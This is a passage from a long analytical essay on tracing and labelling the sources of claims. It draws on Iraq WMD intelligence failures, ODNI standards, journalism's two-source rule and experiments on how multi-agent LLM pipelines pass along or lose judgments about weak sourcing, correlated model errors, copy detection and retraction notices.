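Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to describe their sources, the first of its nine standards for good analysis. Other standards require them to separate evidence from assumptions and to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. The directive also defines words of likelihood as probability ranges, so "likely" means 55–80%.

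The 2002 estimate attributed its judgment on Iraq's mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". An analyst who followed both directives, and who knew what the WMD Commission later found out, might have written something like this:

> Iraq probably has mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Nearly all the reporting comes from one Iraqi engineer. The foreign service that questioned him has not let American officers do so, and nobody has confirmed that he worked where he claims. Three other people supplied one report each, and the DIA has warned that one of the three is a fabricator. In 2000 we could not confirm this reporting, and the same engineer has supplied most of what we have received since.

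Colin Powell could hardly have mistaken this for something based on several good sources. But the directives alone would not have produced it. Analysts take descriptors from the original reports, and Defense HUMINT had distributed Curveball's reports without vetting him. WINPAC's analysts believed Curveball, so they would probably have described him favourably and listed the other three sources as corroboration. For the source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, the rule on endnotes would have had analysts cite the DIA's own report instead of the *Vanity Fair* article, and that report carried no fabrication notice.

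Members of the public would not have seen the label at all, because the agencies remove sourcing information from anything they publish.

### Citing an AI system

In December 2024 ODNI issued a further standard for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a non-public 2017 version and calls on agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. According to Pangea Research, it also contains the agencies' first rules for citing AI. Analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the system contributed and how far to trust it, since the same model can produce different results with a different prompt or settings. Chris Rasmussen, an adviser at ODNI, told GovCIO Media & Research in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts can now cite an AI system's judgments or scores and "how they were determined".

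These details describe how a system produced a text, not where its claims came from. If a chatbot reports that Veramoor dates from 1204, the model's version and the prompt will not lead anyone to the forum post. Another rule in the standard comes closer to identifying the source. When a company supplies data it did not create, the citation should name the original owner or creator, where the data is held and any changes made to it. An AI system that summarizes web pages also passes on information it did not create.

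### Letters for the source, numbers for the claim

Intelligence officers also use a much shorter label, the Admiralty Code, which dates from the 1940s. It has a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information, so a C2 report is probably true and comes from a fairly reliable source. The letter should reflect the source's record, and the number everything else known about the claim.

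In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if they knew only one of its grades. The captains were finishing a course in military intelligence. The table gives their average answers.

| Source | Average probability | Information | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
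| A: completely reliable | 0.86 | 1: confirmed by other sources | 0.93 |
| B: usually reliable | 0.73 | 2: probably true | 0.79 |
| C: fairly reliable | 0.57 | 3: possibly true | 0.61 |
| D: not usually reliable | 0.36 | 4: doubtfully true | 0.38 |
| E: unreliable | 0.18 | 5: improbable | 0.21 |
| F: cannot be judged | not asked | 6: cannot be judged | not asked |

Individual officers varied widely around these averages. Their values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for "fairly reliable" (C) and from 0.15 to 0.70 for "not usually reliable" (D), so one officer could trust a D source more than another trusted a C source. They agreed much more on the order of the grades. Samet had excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the full group would presumably have disagreed more.

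Army doctrine treated the two grades as independent, but only ten of the 37 officers did so. The rest expected an A source to go with a 1, a B source with a 2 and so on, and 24 of the 37 admitted they could not really judge the two separately. An earlier field exercise that Samet describes showed the same pattern. Fewer than half the reports had any grades, 87% of the graded ones had a matching letter and number, and 74% were B2.

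Matching grades can be justified, because reliable sources should produce true reports more often. But a grade that officers give to three out of four reports does little to distinguish those reports from one another.

The best grade for information, a 1, has a different weakness because it depends on confirmation by other sources. The officers gave a report from an unreliable source a probability of 0.40 if it was "possibly true" and 0.75 if other sources had confirmed it. A claim that came back to an agency through an allied service could therefore earn a 1 without any new evidence. Curveball's reports might well have received F1, for confirmed information from a source nobody could judge. Samet saw part of this problem and asked how much the grade meant if a few sources confirmed one another on something highly improbable.

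More recent experiments suggest that how much weight analysts give each grade depends on what they are asked. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed graded reports to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts. When the analysts rated how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source's letter than to the information's number in all three comparisons. When they rated accuracy, they gave more weight to the number in one comparison, and there was no clear difference in the other two. Training is probably not the cause, because 175 people from outside intelligence gave broadly similar answers.

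An earlier study found that analysts give less consistent answers when the two grades conflict. Kelly and colleagues scored consistency differently and found that analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. The earlier result may therefore have come from its scoring method.

### Whether the rules improved assessments

There is little public evidence that the directives made intelligence assessments more accurate. Under Directive 203, agencies must review their own products against the standards, and ODNI reports its findings to Congress. These reviews can show whether analysts follow the rules, but not whether the rules improve their judgments.

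The academic study *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tested whether different people who apply Directive 203 to the same piece of reasoning reach similar verdicts, and whether those verdicts match experts' views. It found the ratings "at least fairly reliable", and training improved both kinds of agreement. Evaluators can thus learn to recognize reasoning that meets the directive's standards. But the study compared their ratings with experts' opinions of the reasoning, and an analyst can reason well from a fabricator's reports and still reach a false conclusion.

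A convincing test would compare similar assessments with and without labels, on questions whose answers later became known. Secrecy makes that hard for outsiders to do. Comparing the years before and after 2007 would not isolate the labels' effect, because the agencies also changed other practices after Iraq. The case for the directives therefore rests mainly on the failures they were designed to prevent.

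### Handing a judgment to another agent

The effect of labels is much easier to test on AI agents, since researchers can run the same case with and without a label. Jiao and colleagues did this with the 100 weak bundles described earlier, each with five web pages that trace back to one poor source. One model read the pages and wrote a short briefing for a teammate. The teammate, another run of a model, then answered the user's question without seeing the pages.

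In some runs the first model also filled in a label. It had to classify the claim's sourcing as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown, mark whether the claim was verified, and give a reason.

| Model | Weak cases it labelled correctly | Laundered with its own briefing | Laundered with its own briefing and label | Laundered with Claude Opus's briefing and label |
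|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

*Number of cases out of 100.*

GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 weak cases when it filled in the label, yet 76 of the answers based on its prose briefing presented the claim as established. Adding its label to the briefing cut that number to 3. But GPT-4o also presented 72 of the same 100 claims as established when it answered directly, with all the pages available. Most of the loss therefore occurs whenever GPT-4o writes ordinary prose, whether or not it passes that prose on. Jiao and colleagues overstate the role of the handoff when they conclude that the judgment "is lost in the handoff, not in the model". Only GPT-4.1 did clearly worse after a handoff, presenting 78 claims as established, against 62 when it answered directly.

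Filling in the label may also help a model recognize circular reporting, because that is one of the options and the model has to consider it even if it would never have raised the possibility unprompted.

Claude Opus classified every bundle correctly, and with its labels the four models laundered none of 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. A cheaper model, gpt-5-mini, also classified every weak bundle correctly, and the four models again laundered none. Jiao and colleagues then used labels from GPT-4.1-mini, which wrongly classified 41 of the weak bundles as having independent primary sources. The four models followed the wrong label in 159 of 164 cases and laundered none of the 236 claims with a correct label.

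The test setup makes it less surprising that the models followed the label. They had no pages to check, their instructions were to take the label into account, and the same model had written both the briefing and the wrong label. A stricter test paired each model's own briefing, usually a confident one, with a contradictory label from Opus. The models followed the label in all 400 cases.

Labels gave identical results whether they were structured records or fixed English sentences with the same content. When Opus instead explained in its own words how well the claim was supported, the models still laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound claims, because Opus sometimes added doubts of its own. Directive 206 guards against a similar problem by requiring analysts to explain any substantial change to a descriptor.

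A label can also be too cautious. Jiao and colleagues tested 20 models as labellers, and nine classified every bundle correctly. But Mistral-7B labelled 95 of the 96 well-supported bundles as weak, along with all 100 weak ones. A pipeline using its labels would almost never launder a claim, but it would also discard nearly all its good evidence.

The labels also had no option for a single reliable source that other pages repeat, such as a registry entry, so Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record. Each handoff in the experiment concerned one claim. A real report may contain dozens, each needing its own label, and nobody has tested whether models would mix up the labels.

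Labels work best when every copy of a claim has one. In a small pilot with 30 bundles, GPT-4o-mini laundered no claims when every page repeated the root's warning and two when only the root had it. When the search results left out the root, and therefore its warning, it laundered 23. The DIA's fabrication notice failed in much the same way.

### A record through five agents

In the experiments so far, software copied the label from one model to the next. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) instead had each agent in a chain of five write the label out again.

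The experiment used only those claims from FEVER, a collection that people had checked against Wikipedia, for which the checkers had found too little evidence to decide. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had any means of verifying the claim. In the text-only version, an agent saw only its predecessor's summary. In the other version, it received a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the available evidence and a history of earlier handoffs, and had to return the record with the claim.

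Cao and Dou ran both versions with five small open models, first with one model at all five stages and then with a different model at each stage. A program compared every output with the original claim. If each implied the other, the output counted as having the same meaning. If the output implied the claim but not the reverse, the agent had added something. The program also split each output into small factual statements and calculated the share that neither the claim nor the evidence supported.

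| After the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original claim | 63% | 97% | 31% | 96% |
| Claim kept, details added | 15% | 0.5% | 29% | 0.7% |
| Original claim contradicted | 11% | 1.6% | 21% | 2.1% |
| Average share of unsupported statements | 31% | 2.1% | 59% | 2.9% |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from the information about sources. Agents in the text-only version wrote summaries, while the others filled in a form with a field for the claim, which encourages copying. With five different models, the measured change in meaning was 0.000 after each of the first three agents, so they apparently copied the sentence almost word for word. A form with the claim but no information about its source might have worked nearly as well. Cao and Dou did not test this,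 and they leave the effect of each part of the record to future work.

Keeping a claim unchanged is also a limited success, because a false claim can stay as stable as a true one. Some of the contradictions in the text-only version may have been corrections. Cao and Dou state that their system does not verify claims or stop them. They did not test whether a reader of the final record would treat the claim as unsupported, which is the effect Jiao and colleagues measured.

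The agents did not always return the record intact. When one model ran the whole chain, 91% of the final records matched what the last agent had received. In the chain of five models, Mistral, at the fourth stage, reproduced the full record in only 65% of cases. Granite scored 99.9% at the fifth, but that score measures only whether its output matched what it received, not whether the record survived the whole chain. Ordinary software can copy a label exactly, so there is little reason to make a language model retype it.

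### Obedient agents and inattentive people

In all these experiments, a label preserved an earlier judgment. GPT-4o's label worked well because GPT-4o had classified 97 of the weak cases correctly, and GPT-4o-mini's helped much less because it had classified only 23 correctly. Similarly, a better descriptor in 2002 would have let Powell see what the analysts thought of Curveball, but it could not have made up for checks that nobody had done.

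People tend to leave source labels off, overlook them or give them their own meanings, as the officials who handled the Iraq reports did. But the agents usually did what the label implied, whether or not the label was correct.

How well models follow labels depends on the instructions, however. In the earlier tests, GPT-4o-mini missed more warnings when its prompt contained only the question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly to a note about copied reports. Labels seem to work most predictably when they have a few fixed meanings and the prompt tells the model to use them.

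People are sometimes right to doubt a source label. Margaret Henoch doubted Curveball although the estimate had called him credible, and she could ask colleagues what they knew about him. An agent that receives a label and a briefing but no pages cannot check in this way, so one wrong label can mislead every agent that uses it. GPT-4.1-mini's 41 mistakes led to 159 confident answers from four different models, and a reader who compared those answers would have found that the models almost always agreed.

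## Checks at the origin and independent second sources

Unlike source labels, two older safeguards do not depend on someone's earlier judgment. One is to examine a claim's original source, and the other is to find a second original source that is independent of the first.

### Vetting after Iraq

Before the Iraq war, the CIA had a procedure for validating informants, but the WMD Commission found that it sometimes amounted to "checking the boxes". Defense HUMINT, which called itself a conduit for Curveball's reports, did not accept that validation was its job. Both services also rewarded officers largely for how many informants they recruited. This encouraged officers to pick people who were easy to recruit, and these people were often relays, several steps removed from any useful information.

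In March 2005 the Commission recommended that the CIA standardize how every agency validates the information it gathers from people, including information that arrives through foreign services. It wanted a new CIA directorate, separate from the Directorate of Operations, to coordinate this work. That October the government gave the coordinating role to the Directorate of Operations, which it renamed the National Clandestine Service.

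The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, had already begun asking the collecting agencies to evaluate their sources while it drafts an estimate. Such a request in October 2002 would have given someone a natural occasion to mention that no American had been able to question Curveball. The Commission found the Council's newer estimates more candid about weak sources. However, the specific recommendations on validation are classified, and outsiders cannot tell how many fabricators the reformed procedures have caught.

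The Curveball case is evidence that vetting can work, since travel records and an interview eventually exposed him. But much of this vetting was possible only after the invasion, when investigators could work in Baghdad.

Vetting can also reject true reports. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. Someone who judges a source by whether the story fits what everyone already believes will accept a fabricator like Curveball and reject an honest witness who contradicts that belief.

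### Asking the original speaker

American courts have a stricter rule, against hearsay. A witness generally may not repeat what someone else said outside the courtroom as proof that it is true. The original speaker may have seen badly, remembered wrongly, lied or meant something else. The usual way to find out is to question that person under oath, because questioning the witness who repeats the statement establishes only what the witness heard.

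The rule against hearsay has many exceptions, such as the one for routine business records. When a statement has passed through several people, American federal courts require an exception for every link in the chain, however reliable the other links are.

If AI agents followed this rule, they would have to exclude almost everything on the web. English civil courts offer a more practical model. Since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they have admitted hearsay and left the judge to decide how much weight to give it. The judge's considerations include whether the party could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness and whether the statement passed through more than one person. An agent could ask both questions about a web page.

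Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar web page almost at once and search elsewhere to find out who is behind it, a practice researchers call lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 students evaluate websites. The fact-checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time taken by the historians and students, who often stayed on the page and trusted its logo or web address.

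Checking other pages is not enough when they have copied the same claim, as they had for Veramoor. Fact-checkers therefore also trace a claim back to where it first appeared, and here only that tracing would lead to the forum post.

### When both sources have heard the same person

Many newsrooms will not print a sensitive claim from an unnamed source until a second source confirms it. The confirmation adds evidence if the two sources are independent, but two people can satisfy the rule even if their information comes from the same origin.

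On 26 May 2004 the editors of the New York Times admitted in a note that several of the paper's articles on Iraq's supposed weapons had relied on Iraqi exiles whose credibility was now in doubt. In a passage quoted by Salon (2004), they wrote that the exiles' accounts "were often eagerly confirmed by United States officials convinced of the need to intervene". The editors added that both the officials and the Times had sometimes fallen for misinformation from these same exiles.

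An unnamed former CIA analyst told Salon that Ahmad Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, would tell the New York Times reporter Judith Miller something. Miller would then ask the White House, where officials had already heard it from Chalabi, and a "senior administration official" would confirm it. Miller disputed that she depended on Chalabi. She said he was one of many sources she had used in Iraq and that the paper had vetted its information very carefully.

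Everyone in this account, except perhaps the exile, could have been honest. An official who had read an INC defector's report could truthfully tell a reporter that the government had the same information. The reporter would have learned more by asking how the government knew. In PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, the media researcher Tom Rosenstiel called the practice "a closed circle" because reporters had sought confirmation from people friendly with the original sources.

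On 8 September 2002 the New York Times reported that Iraq had tried to obtain aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. The article relied heavily on Bush administration officials. That same morning Vice President Cheney discussed the tubes on television and attributed the story to the Times. Viewers could easily have taken the newspaper and the vice president for two independent sources.

The INC claimed credit for 108 news stories from October 2001 to May 2002. McCollam (2004), in *How Chalabi Played the Press*, read all of them and found that about a quarter had little to do with the group's campaign against Saddam Hussein. Most of the others supported some part of the case for war. For one front-page Times article about a supposed terrorist training camp, Chris Hedges had three defectors as sources, enough to satisfy any two-source rule, but the INC had supplied all three, as the article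 disclosed.

Hedges told McCollam that he and his colleagues had tried to vet the defectors and that nobody in Washington had told them the men were unreliable. The lack of warnings was evidence of the men's reliability only if officials with doubts would have spoken up. Michael Isikoff of Newsweek met one of the defectors, decided he could not evaluate the story, and did not write about it.

Few people were behind all this coverage. Carnegie Endowment's *The Iraqi National Con* (2004) quotes a Knight Ridder newspapers investigation that found many of the allegations came from "the same half-dozen defectors". Intelligence services may have had the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspicion of Chalabi Deception Intensifies* reported in May 2004 that the INC had sent defectors to at least eight Western services, and that American analysts then used those services' reports as corroboration.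 A former official told the newspaper that it was "all coming from the same pot".

That last claim calls for caution, because the article relied largely on unnamed officials and counted Curveball among the INC's defectors, although CIA investigators found no link between him and the INC. It is as easy to assume without proof that reports share a source as to assume that they are independent.

### What an agent can check for itself

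An agent can reopen a document at every step of a task for very little money, while no newspaper could afford to have its reporters do the same. Rereading the document works well when it settles the question. For example, an agent needs only Boeing's filing to find out what costs the company reported.

Often the document is only as far back as an agent can trace the claim on the web. An agent can open the forum post about Veramoor and see that the author was guessing. If the author had written "I have seen the charter", the agent would need to question the author or inspect the charter to check this. It could send an email but might get no answer, and it usually cannot visit an archive or walk round a factory to see whether a wall is permanent, which is the kind of check that Curveball's story failed.

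Agents also do not always use the access they have. Jiao and colleagues found that neither of their models in gpt-researcher ever opened the root page. A pipeline that depends on this check should therefore make it a required step.

A newsroom that lacks a second source can send out another reporter, and a pipeline can start another agent. If the second agent reads the same pages, it provides another reading of the same evidence, and in Bara's tests such extra readings soon added very little. Giving the second agent different pages, or using a model from another company, should help, though a different model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

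### Models that are wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models got wrong, since two accurate models often agree because both are right.

On the first leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

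Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A designer who replaces two weak models with two strong ones will get fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are more likely to match.

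Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can mislead models that have nothing else in common. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and the test will count this as a shared error. That possibility matters most for questions that every model gets "wrong". *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions among more than 12,000 put to 37 models. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong answer would have drawn about 23% of them.

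*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions. The vote's lower score is therefore strong evidence of shared errors, unless most of the models were much weaker than the best one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and a user would not know which model to believe.

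A second opinion is less useful when both sources tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and they give the same answer to a new one.

| Assumption about the two models | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| They err independently and choose wrong answers at random | 0.94 |
| They err independently, but choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 0.90 |
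| They fail on exactly the same questions and then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 0.80 |

Even in the last case the second model helps, because 20 answers in 100 are wrong, compared with 30 for one model alone. But a user who assumed independence would expect only 6.

A model that reviews another's work from memory is also least useful for catching the errors they share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often greater for models from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models because it could not recognize right answers to questions it had got wrong.

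### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting it among databases that disagree and do not disclose their sources. Independent databases may share many correct values but should rarely share the same false one. The study of copied misprints in reference lists relies on the same idea.

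In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only source 1 is right throughout.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
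| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong, because sources 4 and 5 copied source 3. With sources 4 and 5 removed, a vote gets every researcher right except Carey, for whom the remaining three sources all differ. Giving more weight to source 1, which has proved more accurate on the other researchers, settles Carey's case too.

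The method calculates how much more likely each match or mismatch is if one source copies the other. Let ε be the chance that an independent value is wrong, n the number of possible wrong values and c the share of values that a copier copies. The odds of copying are then multiplied by

- 1 − c + cn/ε for each shared false value,
- 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) for each shared true value, and
- 1 − c for each difference.

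With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, these factors are 40.2, 1.2 and 0.2. Sources 3 and 4 share three false values and two true ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 94,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, which multiplies the odds by 0.07. Most of this gap comes from the three shared errors rather than from the number of matches, which is five for the first pair and three for the second.

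The calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the user wants to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the true values, use that estimate to detect copying, revise the estimate, and repeat. If a program started by treating the majority vote here as the truth, it would count "Google" and "Microsoft Research" as errors shared by sources 1 and 2. The odds that those two had copied would rise by a factor of 78, compared with 2.5 for sources 3 and 4, and the program would flag the wrong pair as copiers. Looking up one or two researchers on their employers' own websites would help to prevent this, so a few checks at the origin can make the whole method more reliable.

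Dong and colleagues report much better accuracy on both real and artificial data, but the method's basic formula does not show who copied whom. The method also needs many values from each source, so it would not work on a single date like 1204. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that earlier techniques could make the search for true values ten to a hundred times slower.

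Language models pose another problem for this method, which treats a shared false value as a rare coincidence between independent sources. Models that have never seen each other's answers often make the same mistake, so the method would wrongly identify many of them as copying. This does little harm to someone who only wants to avoid double-counting, because such models should be given less weight anyway. But it would mislead someone trying to trace a claim to its origin, who might search for copying that never happened.

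### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes nobody can determine how far two estimates depend on each other. Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors face this problem when a reading may return to its sender as part of another sensor's estimate. Bara points to covariance intersection, a method Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It produces a combined estimate that doesn't understate its uncertainty, however much the original estimates overlap.

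Suppose two agents estimate a company's revenue at $100 million and $104 million, each with a standard error of $4 million, which is a variance of 16. If their errors are independent, the average of $102 million has a variance of 8 and a standard error of $2.8 million. Covariance intersection combines the variances A and B by the rule

1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B,

where P is the variance of the result and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Here P is 16 for any w, so the standard error stays at $4 million. The two agents' agreement earns no extra confidence, because it might come entirely from a shared source.

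For a single number, the method's result is never more precise than the better of the two estimates. The method is more useful when each agent is more precise about a different quantity. If one agent estimates revenue with a standard error of $1 million and costs with a standard error of $3 million, and the other agent's errors are the reverse, equal weights give a standard error of about $1.3 million for both quantities. Assuming independence would give $0.95 million, which might be too low.

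A similar rule for yes-or-no claims averages the logarithms of the odds instead of adding them. Under this rule, five reports that are each right 70% of the time leave the probability at 0.70, which is correct if they are copies and far too low if they are independent. In Bara's experiment, covariance intersection would have kept the interval from 32 readings of one memo as wide as the interval from a single reading, which would have avoided the collapse in accuracy. But with 16 readings of 16 different memos, it would have made the interval four times wider than necessary.

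The guarantee also depends on the agents' own margins of error. If both agents take a false figure from the same memo and state only their uncertainty about reading it, their margins will be too narrow, and so will the combined margin. A 2026 extension by Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, which Bara also mentions, uses partial knowledge of the overlap to make the combined margin less cautious. Logs of which agent read which document would provide that knowledge.

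### Who answers for the check

A reporter who prints a fabrication can lose readers' trust or their job, so they have a reason to check even when no editor insists. This incentive worked badly in the Iraq cases. Doubts about Curveball had to pass through many officials to reach Colin Powell. The WMD Commission found that some of these officials knew of the doubts but didn't realize how much depended on Curveball. Others knew how much depended on him but denied having heard the doubts. Some WINPAC analysts knew both and did not tell Powell.

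The Commission had no authority to blame individuals and recommended that the Director of National Intelligence hold the organizations accountable. Two WINPAC analysts who had pressed for corrections in 2003 had to leave the centre. The Times editors named no reporter in their note, although, according to PBS, Miller had written or co-written ten of the 16 articles they cited. People with reputations to protect may still lose more by questioning a popular claim than by repeating it.

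An AI agent can't lose its job over an error, and unless someone has given it a memory, it starts the next task without knowing about its last mistake. Developers can penalize careless checking in training, but that happens long before anyone relies on a particular report. The people who build and run the pipeline can suffer for its errors, but they may never see a given claim. Each of them could also reasonably assume that the reviewer agent had checked it, much as Drumheller assumed that the agencies had reporting besides Curveball's.

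One reply is that a designer can assign the duty explicitly and log how the agents carry it out. For each important claim, one agent would have to open the root and record its address, the relevant passage and any reason to doubt the author's access to the information. Ordinary software could block the handoff until the record exists, and could send any claim whose root the agent couldn't reach to a named person. It could also flag every conclusion that depended on a single doubtful root. In 2002 and 2003, the officials who knew that a conclusion depended on one source were often not the ones who knew that the source was doubtful. The log would also show who had received which warning, so nobody would have to reconstruct that from memory, as the Commission did with Drumheller and McLaughlin.

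A log can record that an agent opened a page, but not whether it judged the page well. This is the CIA's box-checking problem on a larger scale, since an agent could fill in thousands of boxes an hour. Designers can test a checking agent's judgment by planting false claims that trace back to weak sources and counting how many it rejects. The planted claims should include errors that the writing agent's model tends to make, because a checker with the same weaknesses could miss those and still score well on the rest. A pipeline can run this test overnight, whereas intelligence services could hardly test their officers every week. A checker that fails is also easy to replace, though by then people may already be using the reports it approved.

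## Withdrawing a claim after it has spread

Sometimes a source admits a mistake, or an investigator exposes a forgery, after other people have used the claim. Correcting the original does not change the reports, summaries and decisions derived from it, so someone has to find each of these and decide whether it still stands.

Suppose an agent's notes on Veramoor contain five items, along with what each depends on.

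| Item | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Veramoor dates from 1204 | The forum post |
| 2. Its neighbour dates from 1250 | The neighbour's charter |
| 3. Veramoor is 46 years older | Items 1 and 2 |
| 4. Veramoor is the older town | Item 3, or else item 2 and a tax roll of 1230 that names Veramoor |
| 5. The town will celebrate its 825th anniversary in 2029 | Item 1 |

The forum post's author now withdraws it. Item 1 loses its only support, so items 3 and 5, which depend on it, are no longer supported either. Item 5 is a decision, so someone also has to tell the town council. Item 4 is still supported, because the tax roll shows that Veramoor existed 20 years before its neighbour. Deleting only item 1 would leave the 46 years and the anniversary in place, while deleting everything connected with the forum post would also remove item 4.

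A program can make the same decision if it stores, for each item, every set of roots that would be enough to support it. For item 4 these are {forum post, charter} and {tax roll, charter}. An item is kept if at least one of its sets contains nothing withdrawn. If the charter turned out to be a forgery, item 4 would be withdrawn too, because both of its sets include the charter.

Withdrawing the post doesn't show that 1204 is wrong. It leaves the agent with no date at all.

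### Recall notices in American intelligence

The DIA's fabrication notice of May 2002 did little good, partly because it was not linked to the report it concerned. In August 2005, four months after the WMD Commission reported, ODNI issued standards for withdrawing intelligence. It replaced them in 2020 with a memorandum, *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*, which allows five kinds of notice.

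| Notice | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|
| Administrative revision | To correct something that does not affect the substance, such as a misspelling |
| Substantive revision | To correct the substance without invalidating the report, for example an inaccurate paragraph |
| Administrative recall | To withdraw a report for technical, legal or policy reasons, such as a compromised source |
| Substantive recall | To withdraw a report because of serious doubts about its accuracy, its source or its analysis |
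| FISA-compliance recall | To withdraw a report in order to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |

An agency that revises or recalls a report must notify everyone who received the original, with a separate notice for each report. The notice's title must begin with the type of notice, followed by the original report's title. The text must give the reason, the action recipients should take and a person to contact. Agencies may no longer use other headings, such as "burn notice" or "fabrication notice".

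Each agency that received the withdrawn report must also be able to identify quickly any of its own products that repeat or depend on it, and must promptly tell the readers of those products. The warning therefore follows the same route as the original claim. The memorandum also calls for a shared database where users can check whether a report is still valid.

The memorandum mentions no past case, but these rules closely fit the case of the INC source. Under them, the 2002 notice would have been a substantive recall with the title of his report on it, so analysts would not have had to work out whom it concerned. A search for products that cited the DIA's report might still have missed the October estimate, which cited *Vanity Fair* instead. The public also cannot tell how thoroughly agencies carry out these searches.

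### Retracted papers and the work that used them

A journal that retracts a paper can mark it on its website, but it has no list of recipients and cannot reach everyone who saved a copy. The guidance for journals is also weaker than the intelligence rules. Articles that relied on retracted work "may themselves need to be corrected or retracted", according to publishing-ethics guidelines quoted in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*.

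*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) covers 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed. Half of those with a known retraction date received no more than two citations after the year of retraction, but one received 844. Of 13,252 passages in which open-access articles cited the papers after that year, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Citations acknowledge a retraction more often when it is notorious. An earlier study in the paper's review examined citations of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, which the Lancet fully retracted in 2010. About 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction.

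It is less clear whether retraction reduces citations. Another study in the same review found that citations fell for 240 of 250 papers, but most papers are cited less as they age. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that citations to clinical trials that journals had flagged or retracted rose and fell in much the same way as citations to trials without such notices. Many of the notices had come years after publication.

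Researchers can keep citing a fraudulent trial for years after its retraction. In 2005 the journal Chest published a trial report claiming that omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in patients with the lung disease COPD. It retracted the report in 2008 because one of the authors had falsified data. A later case study examined 112 citations made between the retraction and the end of 2019, and only five mentioned the retraction. Three of those five were in papers by researchers who took part in the case study.

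Another 44 described the trial's methods or results without a warning. The researchers took 35 of these publications, read 152 works that cited them, and found 23 that seemed to repeat the trial's findings secondhand. Eighteen of the 23 had relied on the same 2012 review. An Irish nutrition shop recommended omega-3 fats to athletes partly because COPD patients sometimes receive them, and cited an article that had used the trial. Checking the shop's reference against a list of retractions would not have revealed the problem, because the shop cited the article and not the retracted trial.

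Medical reviews give an idea of how often withdrawing a source changes a conclusion. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had combined data from retracted trials with data from other trials. Of these reviews, 38.3% had appeared after at least one of the retractions. When the researchers recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' analyses without the retracted trials, the effect changed direction in 8.4% and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. One or both changes occurred in 20.6%.

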